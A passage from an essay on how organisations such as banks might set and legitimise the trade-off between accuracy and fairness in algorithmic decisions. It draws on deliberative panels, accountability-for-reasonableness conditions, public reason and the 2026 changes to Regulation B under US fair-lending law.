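Wong's relevance condition comes from the philosopher Gabriele Badano. Critics had objected that Daniels and Sabin never properly explained who counts as fair-minded. Badano wants decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept, which means paying most attention to the individuals with the strongest complaints.

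### Taking one weight through the four conditions

Suppose the bank proposes that one point of accuracy is worth 2.5 points of gap. It would then choose model B, because moving from A to B narrows the gap by three points for each point of accuracy lost, while moving from B to C narrows it by only two.

To meet the publicity condition, the bank has to publish more than the figure of 2.5, because that number alone would mean little to most applicants. Suppose 2,000 of every 10,000 applicants belong to the worse-treated group. The bank could publish this table.

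| | Mistakes among the 2,000 | Mistakes among the other 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 840 (42.0%) | 2,160 (27.0%) |
| Model B | 728 (36.4%) | 2,672 (33.4%) |
| Model C | 716 (35.8%) | 2,784 (34.8%) |

Anyone can now see that choosing B over A means 112 fewer mistakes about the worse-treated group and 512 more about everyone else. People who favored a narrower gap might change their minds.

Under the relevance condition, the bank can't justify choosing B just by saying that a narrower gap would look good in an advertisement. It can argue that one group should not bear far more mistakes than another, and other applicants can reply that the 512 extra mistakes will affect real people too.

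Badano's version of the condition doesn't settle this dispute. If the people facing the highest risk of a mistake have the strongest complaint, the condition favors B, because the highest risk is 36.4% under B and 42% under A. If the people who lose most by the choice have the strongest complaint, it narrowly favors A. Choosing B raises the risk for each person in the larger group by 6.4 percentage points, while choosing A raises it for each person in the smaller group by 5.6. Wong accepts that the condition does not decide between competing claims.

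The condition is also less neutral than it looks. According to Wong, it stops decision-makers from using impersonal reasons, such as overall efficiency, to override the claims of vulnerable people. But overall accuracy is an impersonal total, and a utilitarian thinks such totals are what matters, so she could reasonably object that the procedure is biased against her view from the start.

The revision condition matters once the model is in use. Suppose B's gap turns out to be six points instead of three. B's gap is then nine points smaller than A's, but B is four points less accurate. That is a reduction of 2.25 points for each point of accuracy lost, less than the 2.5 the bank said it would require. Someone should be able to point this out and get an answer. To meet the enforcement condition, a regulator would check that the bank published its reasons and answered its critics.

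### Reasons that others could accept

An applicant rejected by a bank may hear its reasons and still object. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks whose standards should then prevail. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but always deferring to the applicant would let one person with unusual views block even the most accurate and responsible system.

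Binns turns to public reason, an idea that Rawls and others developed for laws. It requires people with power to justify their rules by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. A bank would have to justify both the factual assumptions and the values in its system by such principles.

The same test applies to complaints. In one of Binns's examples, landlords have favoured tenants of a certain religion, and a new scoring system removes that bias. A tenant who used to benefit may find it harder to get a home, but she can't expect others to accept her religion as a reason for favouring her.

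Public reason rules out some weights but still allows a range of them. Avoiding mistakes and treating groups equally are both reasons the public can share, so one bank could defend an exchange rate of two points and another a rate of four. An applicant who would have chosen four can see that her bank's rate of 2.5 rests on considerations she also cares about. That gives her some reason to accept it, provided the bank has answered her arguments for a higher rate.

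Wong thinks voting alone cannot provide this kind of reason. He discusses a proposal to ask people online which facts about a person an algorithm may fairly use, and then design the algorithm according to their votes. Nobody in that process has to give reasons or respond to anyone else's, so the people who lose the vote learn only that they were outnumbered.

### Better weights or legitimate weights?

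People who recommend deliberation often make two separate claims: that it finds better weights than other methods do, and that it makes weights legitimate. If the second claim is right, people should accept the weights even if an expert working alone would have chosen equally good ones.

The usual argument for the first claim is that people with varied experience notice what specialists miss. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, mentions a health-tracking app that Apple described as comprehensive but could not track menstrual cycles. Apple might well have noticed the omission if more women had been on the design team. Similarly, a panel that includes former defendants may add a measure that a court's statisticians had not considered.

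To test the first claim, researchers need a standard for good weights that is not defined in terms of deliberation. No weights are known to be correct, but researchers could give the same facts to a citizens' panel, a group of experts and a survey sample, and ask each how much of one measure they would give up for a gain in another. They could then see which group's weights people still endorse after living with the results for a year. The citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester showed how far two panels agreed, but had no expert group for comparison.

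The legitimacy claim needs different evidence, starting with whether people on the losing side accept the result. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) cites studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision, even an unfavourable one, if they thought the process was fair. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee (who led the WeBuildAI project) and others, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer.

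People in this experiment may have valued having a say, or they may have learned that no better division was available. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge both explanations. A better test would take only the people who still wanted a different result and compare those who had been able to argue for it with those who had not.

To show that people ought to accept the weights, the organisers need an argument that the procedure is fair and a record showing that they followed it. A survey isn't enough, because people can be content with a process that has misled them. Wielinga and Buijsman base their argument on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no influence in return. On this view, a bank dominates its applicants if they have no say in the weights, even if the weights are excellent. Participation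 therefore matters even when it doesn't improve the result, which fits Sen's concern about who is entitled to decide.

This is a good reason to give people influence, but a panel of 20 gives very little of it to the thousands of applicants who are not on the panel. These applicants depend on the panel members to represent them and on the right to appeal.

Charlton and DiStefano (2024) argue in *The ethical canary* that a fair procedure may make a decision more legitimate without giving strong grounds for calling it morally justified. People disagree about what makes a procedure fair, just as they disagree about principles. And in setting health priorities, unlike in tossing a coin, one result can be better than another. They seem right, but people who disagree with a decision can still accept it as legitimate, just as a voter can accept that a party won an election fairly and still think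 the country made a mistake.

Evaluations of priority setting in health care mostly examine procedure. The review *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* found 16 studies that evaluated how organisations set priorities. Eleven looked only at procedure, two only at consequences and three at both. Such studies can show whether organisations met conditions such as publicity, but few of the 16 could show whether the priorities got better.

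### Unequal power and skill

Confident and well-educated people can dominate a discussion, and the weights may then reflect their interests. Daniels cites a study of two committees that decided on new medical technologies. The single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of the cancer committee. Two committees are not much evidence, but adding lay members is an easy remedy.

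Taking part in the deliberation may not be enough if the group's standards of evidence work against someone. In Wielinga and Buijsman's example, a committee asks people of colour to describe everyday slights, then asks them to prove that each was not a misunderstanding. Wong worries that a demand for reasoned argument favours people who are used to arguing. He suggests exploring Young's proposal to also allow other ways of speaking, such as personal stories. A bank's panel could hear from a family the bank had wrongly refused a loan before it discussed how to weigh the measures against each other.

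Lin reports signs that good moderators also reduce the effect of unequal power in small representative groups. They can't do much about inequality outside the group, since a company can still pay for lawyers and lobbyists after the panel ends.

### Technical knowledge

If most people can't understand a weighted sum of fairness measures, the weights they choose may not mean much. The job seekers and human resources employees who had used a fairness dashboard still did badly on a test of how its score worked.

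Panel members don't need to do the calculations, however. They can say how many extra mistakes they would accept to spare a group 112 mistakes, and an analyst can work out the weights. Wong makes the developer responsible for explaining a fairness measure's consequences in ordinary language, and considers a company's use of the measure illegitimate if it fails to do so. Binns similarly thinks people sometimes need to know what goals a system serves more than how it produces each result.

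This division of labour gives analysts a lot of influence, because they choose which consequences to calculate. A panel should be able to get a second opinion from an analyst who doesn't work for the bank.

### The burden on the people consulted

The people a system harms most are often those with the least time and money to spare for meetings. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, whom Wielinga and Buijsman discuss, says that expecting marginalised people to fill the gaps in others' knowledge is like expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. People may also not feel free to refuse an invitation from an office that decides on their benefits.

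Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants and letting them concentrate on the issues that matter to them. Officials should also do their own research on the groups they affect. Helping to govern a system takes less work than helping to design one, because a panel can decide how much a wrongful investigation matters without spending weeks choosing variables. Wielinga and Buijsman think it is unfair to ask people to participate if their participation can't have any effect.

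### Group polarisation

Discussion can push people towards extremes. In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues asked residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and the more conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The residents met in small groups, each drawn from only one city. Most groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and their members' views became more alike.

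Those groups were like-minded by design. A panel chosen by lot from the whole population will usually contain people who disagree, and its organisers can make sure it hears both sides. Lin cites studies suggesting that such panels can help people overcome individual biases. Pierson's students, who were not a like-minded group, held more varied opinions on some questions after their class than before it.

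Small panels can still be lopsided by chance. If the public is evenly split, about 15% of randomly chosen panels of 12 will have at least three quarters of their members on one side. For panels of 36, the figure is about 0.4%. An organisation could use a larger panel, or run several small ones and treat a large difference between their weights as a warning that the result depends on who happened to attend.

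### Protecting a minority

A fair discussion among representative people can still end badly for a minority. The worse-treated group makes up a fifth of the bank's applicants, so it would have four seats on a representative panel of 20. If the other 16 members want one point of accuracy to be worth ten points of gap, the median is the weight they chose and the bank keeps model A.

Wielinga and Buijsman don't think majority voting is enough, and want organisers to make sure that disadvantaged groups are effectively represented. The panel could give the smaller group more seats and require the majority to answer its arguments in writing. These measures would make the four members harder to ignore, but the others could still outvote them.

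A firmer protection is to bar the panel from choosing certain results. Charlton and DiStefano point out that a racist society might support allocating health care by race, and that its support would not justify doing so. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update also called *Accountability for reasonableness*, accept such limits. In their view, justice constrains decisions whatever the procedure, for example by forbidding discrimination.

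### Where the law comes first

The law often sets such limits before anyone discusses weights. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on several grounds, including race and sex. A bank therefore can't use a lower cutoff for one racial group, no matter how much its panel values equal approval rates.

A legal limit, unlike a weight, rules out a model no matter how accurate it is. If a law banned lending models with a gap of more than ten points, Model A would be excluded, and the panel would use its weights only to choose between B and C.

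A very heavy weight on fairness would also exclude A, but it would favour C over B, giving up accuracy to narrow the gap from three points to one. The law in this example doesn't require that. The panel can respect the limit and still care a lot about accuracy among the models that meet it. A bank that only compares the fine for breaking the law with the profit from a more accurate model is treating the limit as a weight.

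Legal limits can change. Regulation B, the lending act's main regulation, used to include an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group, which lawyers call disparate impact. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, a critical account by a consumer law organisation, traces the test to 1977.

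On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, published a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule was to take effect on 21 July. The agency describes the changes as "clarifying the obligations imposed by the statute" in a summary reproduced in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). According to a law firm's analysis, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency removed the effects test and declared that the act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency will stop using statistical evidence of disparate impact under the act.

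A bank that sets its weights now therefore has more freedom under this act than it had in 2025, and the groups that might lose have less protection. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October, so this could change again. A careful panel would check whether its preferred model would still be lawful if the court restored the test.

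Laws leave many choices open, so further participation is not redundant in a democracy, contrary to what some critics think. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that allows generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Passing it would not mean the public had decided that companies may replace translators with AI. Wong adds that laws change slowly and protect familiar groups, such as those defined by race or sex, while an algorithm can disadvantage people according to patterns that no legislator thought of.

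### Consultation that changes nothing

The lending rule also shows why people distrust consultations. Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of which the agency said opposed the rule, and adopted it as proposed. Opponents therefore have little evidence that anything they wrote could have mattered. This doesn't prove that the agency ignored their arguments, since comments are not votes and campaigns can generate thousands of them.

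*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critical works on technical approaches to fairness. Their recurring complaints include a lack of democratic deliberation and the use of fairness measures to avoid regulation. It also describes an earlier case in which American civil rights and feminist activists called insurance pricing discriminatory. The industry presented fairness as a complex technical matter, which shifted the debate from whether insurers should classify people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate.

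Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which companies use the phrase "democratizing AI" so loosely that it deflects scrutiny. She separates three meanings and finds that each can repair some injustices but not others:

- Giving more people access to AI can bring services to those who lack them, such as eye screening for people with diabetes in India. It can also spread a biased tool more widely.
- Involving more people in development can reveal needs that designers missed. But if everyone builds on the same models and data, the same people may keep losing out.
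- Giving the public a role in governance reduces companies' power to decide alone. But industry and the rich can capture elected governments, and majority rule can sideline minorities.

Deliberating about weights is part of governance. Lin asks who chooses the topics, and whether governments and companies will follow only the results that suit them.

The best answer to this objection is for the organisation to commit itself before a panel meets. It should publish which decisions are open, including whether to use the system at all, and promise either to adopt the panel's weights or to explain in writing why it has not. Amsterdam's Participation Council had no such promise, and the city kept developing Smart Check for 20 months after the council advised it to stop. If an organisation has already decided, it should say so and not hold a consultation.

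### Who should convene the panel?

Wong cites the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone significantly affected by a decision should take part in making it, directly or through representatives. He leaves open how to apply the principle, including whether non-citizens should take part. It is hard to apply to a bank's choice of model, because that choice affects future applicants whom nobody can yet identify.

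One model is the Citizens Council set up by NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. The council's members were broadly representative of British adults, and it worked like a citizens' jury on questions that NICE set. In January 2008, for example, NICE asked whether its committees should take the severity of a disease into account and, if so, how.

iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), a presentation from a network that supports health priority-setting, explains that the topics usually came from NICE's own advisory bodies, when they ran into questions that required value judgements. The council's report went out for public comment and then to NICE's board. After a 2014 meeting on equity and efficiency, NICE used the council's findings to update its guidance on social values.

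This arrangement gave the council's views to people who could act on them, but NICE chose the questions and its board made the final decisions. A bank or a court would do better to split these jobs. Whoever has authority to adopt the weights should convene the panel, because nobody else can promise to use the result. An independent body should select the members and let them add questions.

### When to reopen the weights

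Daniels and Sabin's revision condition calls for changes when new evidence or arguments appear. Some new evidence affects only the choice of model. If model B's gap turns out to be six points, the bank can apply its existing exchange rate to the new figure. The bank should revisit the rate itself if it learns that mistakes harm people more than the panel believed, or if someone raises a serious consideration that the panel never discussed. It may also need to revisit the rate if the panel relied on a legal limit that no longer exists.

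Inconsistency is another warning sign. Charlton and DiStefano suggest comparing an institution's stated policy with its decisions in particular cases. They say a persistent mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not what. If the bank says that a point of accuracy is worth 2.5 points of gap but keeps choosing models as if it were worth six, either its weights or its decisions need to be reconsidered.

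A fixed review date also helps, because people who do badly under a system may lack the means to challenge it. The US transplant network set one for its emergency change to its lung score. But if the weights are revised constantly, two similar applicants could get different answers a month apart. The side that lost the last argument needs something new to say to justify reopening it.
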